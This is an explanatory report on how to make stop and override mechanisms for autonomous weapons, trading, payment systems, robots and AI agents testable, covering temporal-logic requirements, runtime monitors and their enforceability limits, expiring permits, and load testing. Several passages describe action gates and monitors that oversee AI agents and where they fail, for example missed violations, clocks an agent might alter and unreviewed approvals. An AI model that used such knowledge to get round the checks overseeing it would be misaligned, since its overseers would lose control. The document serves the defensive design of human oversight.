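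A weapon has to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it has to end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. This rule makes the weapon fail-closed against unintended shots. Had it applied in 2003, it would arguably have required the Patriot missile to abort when it found no ballistic missile, instead of attacking the first object its seeker detected. Aborting would have been the only practical option, because an operator could hardly have considered a new target in the missile's last seconds of flight.

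The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts certain weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. A person must supervise an exempt weapon, which may select objects such as missiles as targets, but not people. The rules on design, training and testing still apply to these weapons.

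The directive requires that the supervisor be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. This sets a deadline for the override, but the directive does not give it in seconds. If a ship has 20 seconds to respond to a missile and the software uses 15 of them, the operator has 5 seconds to veto the shot. Giving the operator longer would require detecting the missile sooner or intercepting it later.

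The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. For air defence, these tests need to include friendly aircraft as well as enemy missiles. In a 2005 assessment, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, said that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators that could load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

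The 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was due by 3 September, but no revision appears to have been published by early December.

Researchers disagree about what the update should change. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, even if the software carries no explosives. This matters for stopping an attack, because disabling one drone does not prevent the software from sending another to the same target. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

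The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Two weeks later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO asked about a separate set of guidelines, so the answers do not show that any project broke Directive 3000.09, but they suggest that some problems could go unnoticed once these systems are in use.

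### Could automated forces start a war?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war" in which automated forces react to one another faster than leaders can intervene, much as trading programs reacted to one another in the flash crash of 2010. If two countries let their systems return fire within 10 seconds, a single mistaken shot could lead to 30 exchanges in five minutes, before either government had worked out what was happening.

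Scharre's *Army of None* opens with a case in which a person had time to doubt a machine's warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. An automatic response would have relied on the faulty warning.

One objection to Scharre's argument is that commanders would restrict what software could attack, because they have strong reasons not to let it start a war. But a government may loosen those restrictions if it expects its opponent to act faster. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that human review can be a structural disadvantage against an opponent that doesn't use it. If both sides believe this, each may remove human review even though it would prefer that both keep it.

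The risk also depends on what the systems shoot at. A ship that destroys an incoming missile has not attacked the other country's territory, and its survival gives its government time to consider a response. Such automatic defence can therefore make escalation less likely. A system that fires back at the launch site is much more dangerous, because each response can trigger another. A defensive system close to a border is also much more dangerous if it mistakes a foreign aircraft for a missile.

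A market halt works because an exchange can stop trading for everyone at once. Nobody can impose the same pause on two armed forces, and a country that pauses alone may leave itself exposed. Countries could agree on a pause in advance or set up emergency communications, but either would work only if their automated forces waited long enough for people to use it. No war is known to have started this way, so Scharre's argument rests mainly on the comparison with markets and near misses such as the one in 1983.

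### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023, they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group has considered limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, operating time and operating area. These limits resemble some of the requirements in Directive 3000.09.

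The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaign groups want a binding treaty, while the United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is enough. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Even a protocol adopted in November would not take effect until six months after 20 countries had accepted it, and it would bind only countries that accepted it.

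### Automated cyber defence

Automation is easier to justify in cyber defence because people can reverse many wrong decisions. An administrator can reconnect a computer that software mistakenly blocked from a network, but nobody can restore an aircraft that a missile has destroyed. Cyber defenders also have less and less time to act. According to an industry tracker cited in a Cipher Brief article, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The article recommends separating reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from wider ones, instead of requiring a human in the loop for everything. A defender could, for example, let software block a suspicious connection for ten minutes while a person investigates, but require approval before it deletes data. Even a reversible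 block can do lasting harm if it disconnects a hospital's equipment during an operation, so the software also needs a list of systems that it may not disconnect by itself.

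## Writing the requirement so that it can be checked

Neither the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a time limit in seconds for stopping a system, so two testers could time the same stop and disagree about whether it complies. A company that promises "a human can always intervene" has the same problem, because no test result would clearly show that the promise had been broken.

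### From a promise to a test

The promise becomes testable once its author has settled seven points. The table does this for refund software that a supervisor can stop.

| Part | What the promise leaves open | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intervene when? | When the supervisor presses "stop" |
| State | What counts as stopped? | The software sends no refunds, including queued ones, until somebody restarts it |
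| Deadline | How soon? | Within 2 seconds |
| Load | How busy can the system be? | At up to 1,000 refunds a second |
| Share of cases | How reliably? | In at least 999 of 1,000 stops, and within 10 seconds in the rest |
| Above that load | What happens then? | The software refuses new refunds |
| Authority | Who decides? | The supervisor alone can stop it; a risk manager must agree to a restart |

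Timing starts at the trigger, here the supervisor's button press, so the requirement covers only the command and settling parts of the stop time. The firm needs separate limits for detection and for the supervisor's decision. Otherwise the system could pass every test and still stop too late.

Europe's RTS 6 trading rules require alerts within five seconds and action "as soon as possible" afterwards. A tester can check the limit for alerts but not the duty to act, because "as soon as possible" sets no deadline.

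Faster refunds leave less time for a stop, so a 2-second deadline may become too long. The requirement can instead limit the number of wrong refunds or have the software calculate a deadline for each case. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of security checks between vehicles and roadside equipment, takes the second approach. The software calculates the deadline when a request arrives and records it with the request, so a checker only has to compare two times.

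A time limit that applies to only a share of cases needs a second limit for the rest. A requirement that 999 of 1,000 stops take less than 2 seconds would be met even if the remaining stop never happened, so the table adds a 10-second limit.

The requirement should cover whether the person in charge has time to respond, as well as who that person is. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a contract for AI agents that specifies the reviewer's role, the response deadline and measures of capacity such as queue length. If a required review misses its deadline, the agent must postpone the action or stop, rather than treat silence as approval.

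Zabolotnii also wants each mandatory condition to block the action by itself, so good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure. In tests on 174 constructed cases from AI coding, a rule that added up risk scores let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. The same rule matched the separate conditions after Zabolotnii tuned it in hindsight, so their main advantage is that they don't depend on finding the right weights and threshold.

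### Three formulas

Timed temporal logic is a notation for rules about events and when they happen. An author who uses it must specify details that an English sentence can leave unclear, and a program can check a log against the finished rule. Three formulas cover most requirements for stops and overrides. In them, □ means "at every moment", A → B means "if A, then B", and ¬ means "not". ◇≤d means "at some moment in the next d seconds", and ◆≤p means "at some moment in the last p seconds".

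□ (violation → ◇≤d halted)

A system that halted for a millisecond and then resumed would satisfy the requirement *whenever a violation occurs, the system is halted within d seconds*. The author therefore also has to require that the system stay halted until an authorised person restarts it.

□ (¬◆≤h signal → ◇≤d safe)

*Whenever the system has received no signal from the supervisor for h seconds, it reaches its safe state within d seconds.* The system may therefore run for up to h + d seconds after the last signal. The requirement also covers a signal that never arrives. But a program that sends the signal automatically can keep sending it after the supervisor has left, so the signal's arrival shows only that the program is running.

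□ (action → ◆≤p permit)

A requirement could be written as *no action occurs unless somebody issued a permit in the last p seconds*. Under this rule, a permit for a $10 refund would also cover a $1 million transfer. First-order logic can attach details to events, so the rule can require the permit to match the action's recipient and amount.

The third formula refers only to past events, so a monitor can determine whether it holds at the moment of the action. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013), a study of the Android phone system, uses only formulas of this kind. The first two formulas refer to future events, so a monitor may have to wait d seconds to determine whether the system complied.

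None of the formulas allows exceptions, so one late stop in a million violates the first. An author who accepts some late stops has to state the permitted share next to the formula.

### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor can report a violation after it happens or prevent it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program before it takes a forbidden step. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules that forbid some bad thing from ever happening. A violation of such a rule shows after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

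"The system stops within d seconds" is a safety property, because the log shows a breach once d seconds have passed without a stop. Without the deadline, the requirement becomes "the system eventually stops", which is not a safety property. However long the system has run, it might still stop later, so the monitor can never detect a breach to act on and no test can show a failure.

Schneider adds that even some safety properties are unenforceable, because a monitor cannot stop time. His example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program neither stops the clock nor provides the resource. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the count.

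*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A halting monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by preventing the login, but it cannot enforce "a delivery follows every request within three time units" because it cannot make the delivery happen.

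The permit formula is like the login rule, so a simple gate can enforce it. The other two formulas are like the delivery rule, but a monitor that can only halt the system can still enforce them when the required state is a halt. It must halt the system early enough for everything to settle within d seconds. An aircraft or a power grid needs a monitor that can make the system take action as well as halt it.

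Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, describe a monitor that can do this. It can cause some actions as well as suppress others, and it gets a chance to act before every tick of its clock. If the law requires a company to delete a customer's data within 30 days, for example, the monitor can order the deletion just before time runs out. This works only if the interval between ticks, t, is long enough:

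t > δS + 2δSE + δE

Here δS is the longest time the system needs to report its actions and carry out the monitor's reply, δSE is the longest time a message takes in one direction, and δE is the monitor's longest delay. If these are 2, 3 and 5 milliseconds, t has to exceed 13 milliseconds, so a 20-millisecond tick would be safe. If heavier traffic raised the monitor's delay to 50 milliseconds, t would have to exceed 58 milliseconds, and the guarantee would no longer hold with that tick. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's later tool, which can enforce realistic rules at maximum rates of 1,000 to 10,000 events a second.

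Physical systems can also become unsafe between ticks. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, use the example of a faulty cruise control that has to stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. Their monitor receives a command from the controller once a second, calculates how the gap will change and substitutes its own command if the car would otherwise get too close. It responded in 4.67 milliseconds on average, although a guarantee depends on the longest response time. The method assumes that a safe command is always available, and it works only for models simple enough for a computer to calculate which states the system can reach. The example also assumes that the car in front drives at a constant 50 km/h, so it does not show that the monitor could cope with sudden braking.

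AI agents have a different problem, because they often take actions that nobody can undo. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a gate that approves or blocks each action before it happens and never interferes with an agent that follows the rules. The gate can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can store enough history to apply it. For a payment assistant, enforceable rules include a daily cap for each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. The cap also needs a clock that the agent cannot change.

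The gate cannot enforce the rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". If it lets a payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the agent was about to confirm. A system that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule. Ray's result assumes that the gate judges each action correctly, and it ignores the time needed to block an action. In practice, the result therefore does not cover a rule such as "never email personal data to strangers", because the gate has to rely on a fallible model to recognise personal data.

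### A system that never runs

A system that never acts satisfies the permit formula, and one that stays halted satisfies the first formula too. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a safety property by applying a stricter rule, even one that forbids everything. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) therefore distinguishes rules that a monitor can enforce at all from those it can enforce while intervening only when necessary. A written requirement needs a similar limit on unnecessary stops, because without one the system may be safe but go unused.

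Ray tested a gate that used a small language model to judge an agent's actions. The gate cut the share of runs with a successful attack from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

A formula can also fail because its events do not match what the system does. Schneider notes that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the ban's author has found every way to send one. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues (2025) likewise make developers responsible for ensuring that each action reports the right event. In another of Zabolotnii's tests, an AI model from a different company wrote new cases without seeing the checks. The separate conditions and the tuned score both let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions, because neither could act on a problem that no check had detected.

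### Expiring permits

An expiring permit lets a system act for a limited time, and a gate blocks any action without a valid permit. The supervisor, a person or a program, has to keep renewing it. If the supervisor crashes or loses its connection, the permit runs out and the actions stop. No stop command has to get through, as with a train's air brake. This also turns the second formula, which requires the system to do something when a signal is lost, into the third, which a simple gate can enforce.

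A permit limited only by time gives less protection as the system speeds up. If a fault begins just after a 10-second permit is renewed, the software can send 100 wrong refunds before the permit expires at 10 refunds a second, or 10,000 at 1,000 a second. A permit for "10 seconds or 100 refunds, whichever comes first" limits the number of wrong refunds to 100 at either speed. But at the higher speed it runs out after a tenth of a second, so either a program must renew it or the refunds must wait.

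The design assumes that every action goes through the gate and that the gate's clock is right. If the clock runs 3 seconds behind, permits last 3 seconds too long. The design also assumes that the supervisor checks something before each renewal. A program that just renews permits on a timer protects against its own crash but not against bad refunds. Short permits also mean that every brief network fault causes a stop, which tempts staff to make the permits longer.

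Under Zabolotnii's contract, an approval also lapses if the context, the rules, the software component, or the action's input or output changes before the agent acts. An agent therefore cannot get approval for one version of a program and then run another.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A separate switch monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

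Suppose a warehouse robot approaches a wall at speed v. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and checking and switching together take up to 0.2 seconds. If the robot doesn't accelerate in that time, the switch has to act when the distance to the wall is no less than

0.2v + v² / (2 × 2)

The stopping distance is 1.4 metres at 2 metres per second and 4.8 metres at 4 metres per second. A fixed limit of 1.5 metres would be safe at the lower speed but cause a collision at the higher one. A switch that calculates the distance from the current speed meets the requirement at both speeds.

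The calculation is reliable only if its model is accurate. If a wet floor halves the braking, the faster robot needs 8.8 metres instead of 4.8. A faulty sensor that both controllers share can give wrong data to them and to the switch. Simplex also needs a simple controller that can do an acceptable job. A payment company might have one that pays only regular bills to known accounts, but nobody has a simple, verified program that could take over from an AI agent halfway through writing software. In that case the fallback may be just to stop, which helps only if stopping is safe.

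### Limits that people adjust slowly

Manheim's dynamic safety envelopes let machines act at full speed inside limits that people, assisted by software, can change at a slower pace. Manheim places them between two existing kinds of limit, those that come with a proof and those that give a much weaker guarantee. Self-driving cars, for example, provably will not collide if they all keep far enough back to stop even when the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Market halts give a weaker guarantee because they use simple thresholds without a full model of the market.

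Manheim illustrates a dynamic envelope with software that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An opponent might feed it misleading messages until it bans innocent users. A second program would look for sudden changes in account behavior. When it found one, the banning software would stop for review or leave the new data out of its training, so people could investigate without rushing.

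This approach assumes that the limits remain suitable until people can change them, and that the second program detects when they are no longer suitable. A sudden change that looks normal would defeat it, and an opponent who changes tactics gradually might too. Manheim calls the approach a stop-gap and knew of no working example in 2018.

People may also forget to tighten a limit they have loosened, as Citigroup did after the market turmoil of March 2020. A loosened limit can be set to expire, so that it returns to its old value unless somebody renews it. Manheim suggests that a regulator or an industry group could set the limits instead of the company that runs the system, which would make it harder for the company to loosen them under commercial pressure.

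### Slowing the system on purpose

A firm can also keep an old stop adequate by limiting the system's speed. A rate cap limits how many actions the system completes each second, and so how many faulty ones get through before it stops. A minimum delay holds each action for a fixed time before it takes effect. If the hold is longer than the whole stop time, staff can cancel the faulty actions before any of them take effect.

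A rate cap and a hold are both easy to test, but they take time and capacity. At a cap of 10 a second, 500,000 refunds take nearly 14 hours. With a 30-second hold, software that handles 1,000 refunds a second always has 30,000 waiting, and the stop has to be able to cancel them all. Delays can also do harm when the action is protective, such as blocking a cyberattack or firing at an incoming missile.

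Manheim objects that working at human speed often defeats the purpose of using AI. This objection is strong where speed is the main benefit, as in high-speed trading, but much weaker for payments, since few customers would notice an extra minute. A firm can also delay only the actions that are hard to undo. It then has to limit the total as well as each action, as trading firms do.

### A requirement for a payment system

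The following requirement combines a hold, a permit and a rate cap. It is for an imaginary company whose software pays online sellers an average of $50 per payment. A gate sends the payments to the bank, and they are final once sent. A separate monitor compares the payments with sales records.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | This requirement covers payments of up to $5,000. A person must approve each larger payment. |
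| 2. Hold | The gate holds every payment for at least 60 seconds. |
| 3. Permit | The gate releases a payment only under a permit that the monitor issued in the last 10 seconds. A permit covers at most 200 payments and $20,000 in total. Each new permit cancels the previous one. |
| 4. Trigger | A stop begins when the duty manager or a risk officer presses "stop", or when the monitor finds a payment with no matching sale or a second payment for the same sale. |
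| 5. State | The gate releases nothing and keeps all held payments for inspection. The monitor issues no permits. This state lasts until a restart under clause 9. |
| 6. Deadline | The gate stops releasing payments within 2 seconds of the trigger in at least 99.9% of stops, and within 12 seconds in the rest. The monitor stops issuing permits within 2 seconds. |
| 7. Load | Clauses 2 to 6 apply at every rate up to 100 payments a second. |
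| 8. Above that load | The gate still releases no more than 100 payments a second. When 20,000 are waiting, it refuses new ones and alerts the duty manager. |
| 9. Authority | The duty manager or a risk officer can order a stop alone, but both must agree to a restart. Only the risk committee can change a limit. A loosened limit returns to its old value after seven days unless the committee renews it. |
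| 10. Unnecessary stops | The system makes no more than one unnecessary stop a month, averaged over a year. |
| 11. Records | The gate and the monitor log every trigger, permit, release and stop, using a clock that the payment software cannot change. |

Clause 6 allows 12 seconds in case a stop command never reaches the gate. The monitor stops issuing permits within 2 seconds, and the last permit expires within another 10. At most 200 payments go out in those 2 seconds and 200 more under the last permit. This backup fails if the monitor misses the trigger too, so the button needs separate connections to the gate and the monitor.

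The hold keeps each payment from leaving for 60 seconds, which allows time to detect a fault before the stop is triggered. If the software starts creating wrong payments and the monitor finds the fault within 48 seconds, none of them leaves, even with the slowest permitted stop. If detection takes 90 seconds and the stop takes 2, up to 3,200 wrong payments leave, worth about $160,000 at the average size. The monitor can trigger the stop itself because the supervisor would often be too slow to prevent this by hand.

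Suppose the company later installs software that creates 1,000 payments a second instead of 100. The gate still releases only 100 a second, so no more payments get out during a stop than before. The number on hold, normally 6,000, grows by 900 a second, and after about 16 seconds the gate starts refusing new payments.

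## Testing stops and overrides under load

Clause 6 requires payments to stop within 2 seconds at any rate up to 100 payments a second, and the duty manager is most likely to need the stop when the system is busy or partly broken. If an engineer at the payment company pressed "stop" on a quiet morning and payments ceased within a second, that would test the clause only once, at a low rate, with every part working.

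### A test programme

The engineers can work through these steps on a copy of the system:

1. Run it at a low rate, such as 25 payments a second, until response times settle.
2. Introduce one fault.
3. Trigger the stop at a random moment.
4. Record how long the payments took to cease, both from the fault and from the trigger, and count the payments that left in that time.
5. Restore the system and repeat, first with the same fault and then with the others.
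6. Raise the rate to 50, 75 and 100 payments a second, then to 125, 150 and 200, and repeat everything.

| Fault | How to cause it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow check | Delay the monitor's comparison with the sales records | Does the monitor renew permits before it has finished checking? |
| Lost signal | Disconnect the button or the monitor from the gate | Does the gate stop within 12 seconds? |
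| Stale data | Give the monitor yesterday's sales records | Does the monitor detect that the records are old? |
| Full queue | Fill the gate with 20,000 held payments | Does the stop command wait behind them? |

The rates above 100 test clause 8, which covers what happens under overload, and show how close the system is to a sudden decline. *Pushing the Limits* (2021) describes a test of a remote-controlled robot's video link, in which researchers switched on interfering radio devices two at a time and ran each setting for a minute. With a few devices, the video could catch up after each disturbance. With six or eight, the link carried much less data, a drop that a test ending at four would have missed.

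Testing each load setting for a minute can be too short to show a queue filling up. At 100 payments a second, the 60-second hold keeps 6,000 payments in the gate. At 110 a second, the number held grows by only 10 a second, so the gate takes about 23 minutes to reach 20,000 and start refusing payments.

The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of range just before its operator sent the stop command. Its motor controller kept carrying out the last message it had received. Engineers who always disconnect the signal well before the stop could miss this fault. In the payment system, the worst moment to lose the signal is just after the monitor issues a permit, because the gate can use that permit for another 10 seconds.

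In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cut the signal to a two-legged robot by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna or the wired link, or stopping the safety controller. The robot would fall over if it lost power, so its stop has to leave it standing. In all 12 trials, it stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and stayed standing.

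They also divided the stop into stages, from the light curtain's 11 milliseconds to the robot's own 0.3 to 1 second, and calculated a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. That total appears to use the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the signal fails, the robot may wait up to 192 milliseconds before reacting, which brings the total to about 1.3 seconds, the same as the slowest trial. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 24 cm in the extra 0.15 seconds, so the light curtain would need to be that much further away.

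### Why the slowest responses matter most

In *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the designers of a rescue robot switched its wireless emergency stop 1,000 times in each of five settings. With a clear view at 12 metres, the signal took 8 milliseconds on average and 29 at most. With a pillar in the way at 3 metres, the average was still 8 milliseconds, but the slowest signal took 113. The designers timed how quickly power returned when they released the stop, so the figures cover the radio link and the switch but not the time a moving robot takes to halt.

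Tail latency is the delay of the slowest responses. It matters more than the average because most of the harm can come from a few late stops. Suppose refund software issues 1,000 wrong refunds a second, and 999 of 1,000 attempts to stop it take half a second while one takes a minute. The average of 0.56 seconds barely reflects the slow stop, which lets through 60,000 wrong refunds instead of the usual 500.

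The more servers a stop has to reach, the more likely it is to be delayed. If it has to reach 100, and each is slow one time in a thousand, about one stop in ten has to wait for at least one slow server.

Engineers need to report the slowest 0.1% separately for each load and fault. Suppose they run 2,970 stop tests on a quiet system, all on time, and 30 at full load, of which 3 are late. Overall, 99.9% of the stops meet the deadline, even though 10% of those at full load miss it.

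The test program can miss slow responses. If it waits for each reply before sending the next payment, it sends nothing while the system is frozen. A 10-second freeze then produces one slow result, whereas real traffic at 100 payments a second would have left 1,000 payments waiting. The program has to keep sending at the chosen rate and count a stop that never finishes as a failure.

### Testing on the same network and processors

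A stop command usually shares cables, queues and processors with the traffic it has to halt. *Time-Sensitive Networking for robotics* (2018) reports how long control messages took on a link that could carry 1,000 megabits a second:

| How the network handled the messages | Slowest message, idle link | Slowest message, 900 megabits a second of other traffic |
|---|---|---|
| In the same queue as other traffic | 1.2 µs | 2,114 µs |
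| In a queue with higher priority | 1.2 µs | 13 µs |
| In reserved time slots | 1.2 µs | 1.2 µs |

On an idle link, the three designs look the same. Under load, the slowest message in the shared queue took about 1,800 times as long. A 2-millisecond delay hardly matters to a payment system with a 2-second deadline, but with a longer queue, a stop command waiting behind 20,000 payments that leave at 100 a second would arrive 200 seconds late.

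Giving the stop button its own cable removes the network delay but not the delay inside the computer. *Towards a distributed and real-time framework for robots* (2018) explains that, under heavy traffic, Linux may hand incoming messages to a background task that has no special priority. Other work on the processor can then delay a message that has already arrived. The test therefore has to load the network and the processor at the same time, using the live system's priorities.

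### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose each stop fails with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a stop has a small probability p of failing on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about 5% when np is 3. So if n trials produce no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. To show that a stop fails at most once in a thousand trials, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

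| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate they leave open |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 12 successful stops that Ding and colleagues report are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. (The rule gives 25% because it is less accurate for small numbers of trials.) They tested each of four ways of losing the signal only three times, and three successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

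The payment company needs 3,000 trials at each load, because passing every trial at 25 payments a second is weak evidence that the system will work at 100 a second. If it wants the same assurance for each of the four faults and for a healthy system, it needs 105,000 trials across the seven loads. At a minute each, they would take 73 days on one copy of the system, or about a week on ten. It could instead split 3,000 trials at each load across the five conditions, but 600 trials per condition would rule out only failure rates above 0.5% for each.

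One late stop raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. But the company has to choose its rule in advance. If it plans on 3,000 trials and extends the test only when one stop is late, a system that fails once in a thousand times has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. If engineers repair the fault, they have to start counting again from zero.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand presses in one afternoon all use the same software and the same digital certificate. If the certificate expires next month, every later press may fail. Past successes are evidence only that the parts they used work, which is why Cloudflare's earlier uses of its kill switch gave no warning of the outage in December 2025.

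Some parts need deliberate testing because they rarely run. If the stop command fails to reach the gate once in a thousand times, 3,000 ordinary trials test the 12-second backup only about three times. Engineers have to block the command to test the backup properly.

### Where to run the tests

A simulation can cover thousands of rare or dangerous situations, but it includes only the delays and faults its designers add. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test of software that checks an AI agent's actions before a robot carries them out. The check took less than one microsecond in 99% of cases. The researchers estimate that passing messages on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, so the simulation left out nearly all of the delay. Even the longer delay would be short for a robot, but the simulation could not have shown that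 the delay on a real robot would be that short.

A staging copy runs the real software on separate computers with artificial traffic. It can reveal slow queues, wrong permissions and faulty timeouts. But it is often smaller than the live system and uses tidier data, so it may miss a fault that appears only when hundreds of servers restart together, as happened at Google.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the machine. They can simulate a sensor failure at full speed without endangering anyone, and the controller's response time is real. The performance of the simulated brakes depends on the model's assumptions, so someone also has to time the real brakes.

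A live drill tests the whole chain, including passwords, alarms and people. It can interrupt service for real customers, so a company can start with one server or a small share of its traffic. Because nobody can run 3,000 full drills, live drills are better for finding mistakes than for proving a low failure rate.

### What European trading rules require

Few rules specify how heavily to load a system when testing its stops. Article 10 of RTS 6, the European Commission regulation on algorithmic trading, does, and Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. Once a year, a firm must test its trading systems with twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and with twice its highest trading volume in that period. The tests must not affect live trading, and they must also cover the controls in Articles 12 to 18, which include the kill switch, pre-trade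 limits and real-time alerts.

Doubling the peak gives firms a clear minimum, but the article does not say whether the peak is per day or per second. Suppose a firm handles 10 million messages on its busiest day. Over eight and a half hours, that averages 327 a second, or 654 when doubled. If its busiest second had 5,000 messages, a test at 654 would be far too easy. A faulty program can also create much more traffic than the firm has ever had, and that is when staff would need the kill switch.

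Article 10 sets no time limit for a stop. The systems and controls have to "withstand" the load, so a firm could argue that a kill switch passed even if it took a minute to work. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys describes the tests as covering "extreme but plausible market conditions", but Article 10 leaves firms to design them to suit their own trading.

The risk managers have to write up the results in a yearly validation report, which senior management approves. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. The firm has to correct the problems it finds.

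### The FCA's review of ten trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) gives some idea of how well firms follow these rules. The regulator read the latest self-assessments and validation reports of ten large, medium and small firms that trade with their own money. It then requested more data and met firms to discuss particular points.

It found that simulations were the weakest part of firms' testing. Some firms tested their algorithms on few market scenarios or used methods that "lacked sophistication", and some had no written testing procedures. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors to run the simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendors had developed the algorithms. Some firms also relied mainly on post-trade checks to detect improper trading. The better firms used data from periods of market stress,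 added new crises soon after they happened, and ran simulations often, not only before a launch.

Live testing was more careful. Firms introduced algorithms slowly and sent small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many treated an old algorithm as new when they took it to another market. Most firms also tested, as required, whether their algorithms worked with each exchange's systems, although some kept poor records of these tests.

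All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many of them an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's gateway. But in some cases nobody had clearly recorded who was responsible for them. Some compliance staff did not understand the controls well, which limited their ability to challenge the traders. Most firms kept full lists of their algorithms, but some lists did not say who could operate each one. At some firms, a few people had to investigate a large number of alerts about possible market abuse.

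The FCA thought self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, but some firms had left out whole topics, such as outsourced IT. It gave every firm individual feedback. It also required two of them to give formal assurances of progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request.

The review mostly describes what "some" or "many" firms did, without giving numbers. It gives no results from the doubled-volume tests and does not mention kill switches, so it doesn't show how quickly any of the ten firms could stop trading. Good pre-trade limits make this less worrying, but problems have continued elsewhere in the industry. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator told wholesale banks to strengthen their controls after failures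 had left gaps in monitoring undetected and created unintended positions.

### Testing the gate is not testing the person

Tests of a system that waits for human approval have to check both that the gate blocks anything nobody has approved and that the person refuses anything harmful.

Qin and colleagues tested an approval gate without human approvers. In a simulated workplace that robots shared with people, an AI agent asked to perform medium- and high-risk actions, some with approval and some without. The gate blocked every unapproved high-risk request, and when the researchers removed it, every such request went ahead. But a random number generator supplied the approvals, so a harmful request was as likely to be approved as a harmless one. The researchers acknowledge this and leave tests with real approvers to a later study.

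If a perfect gate relies on a reviewer who recognises 60% of harmful requests, the other 40% still go through. The gate also cannot prevent dangers that begin after approval. In the same simulations, the software that monitored actions in progress missed 38.7% of violations, and it detected people coming too close in only 24.8% of cases. That detection rate was low largely by design, because the software checked people's distance only in the shared workplace.

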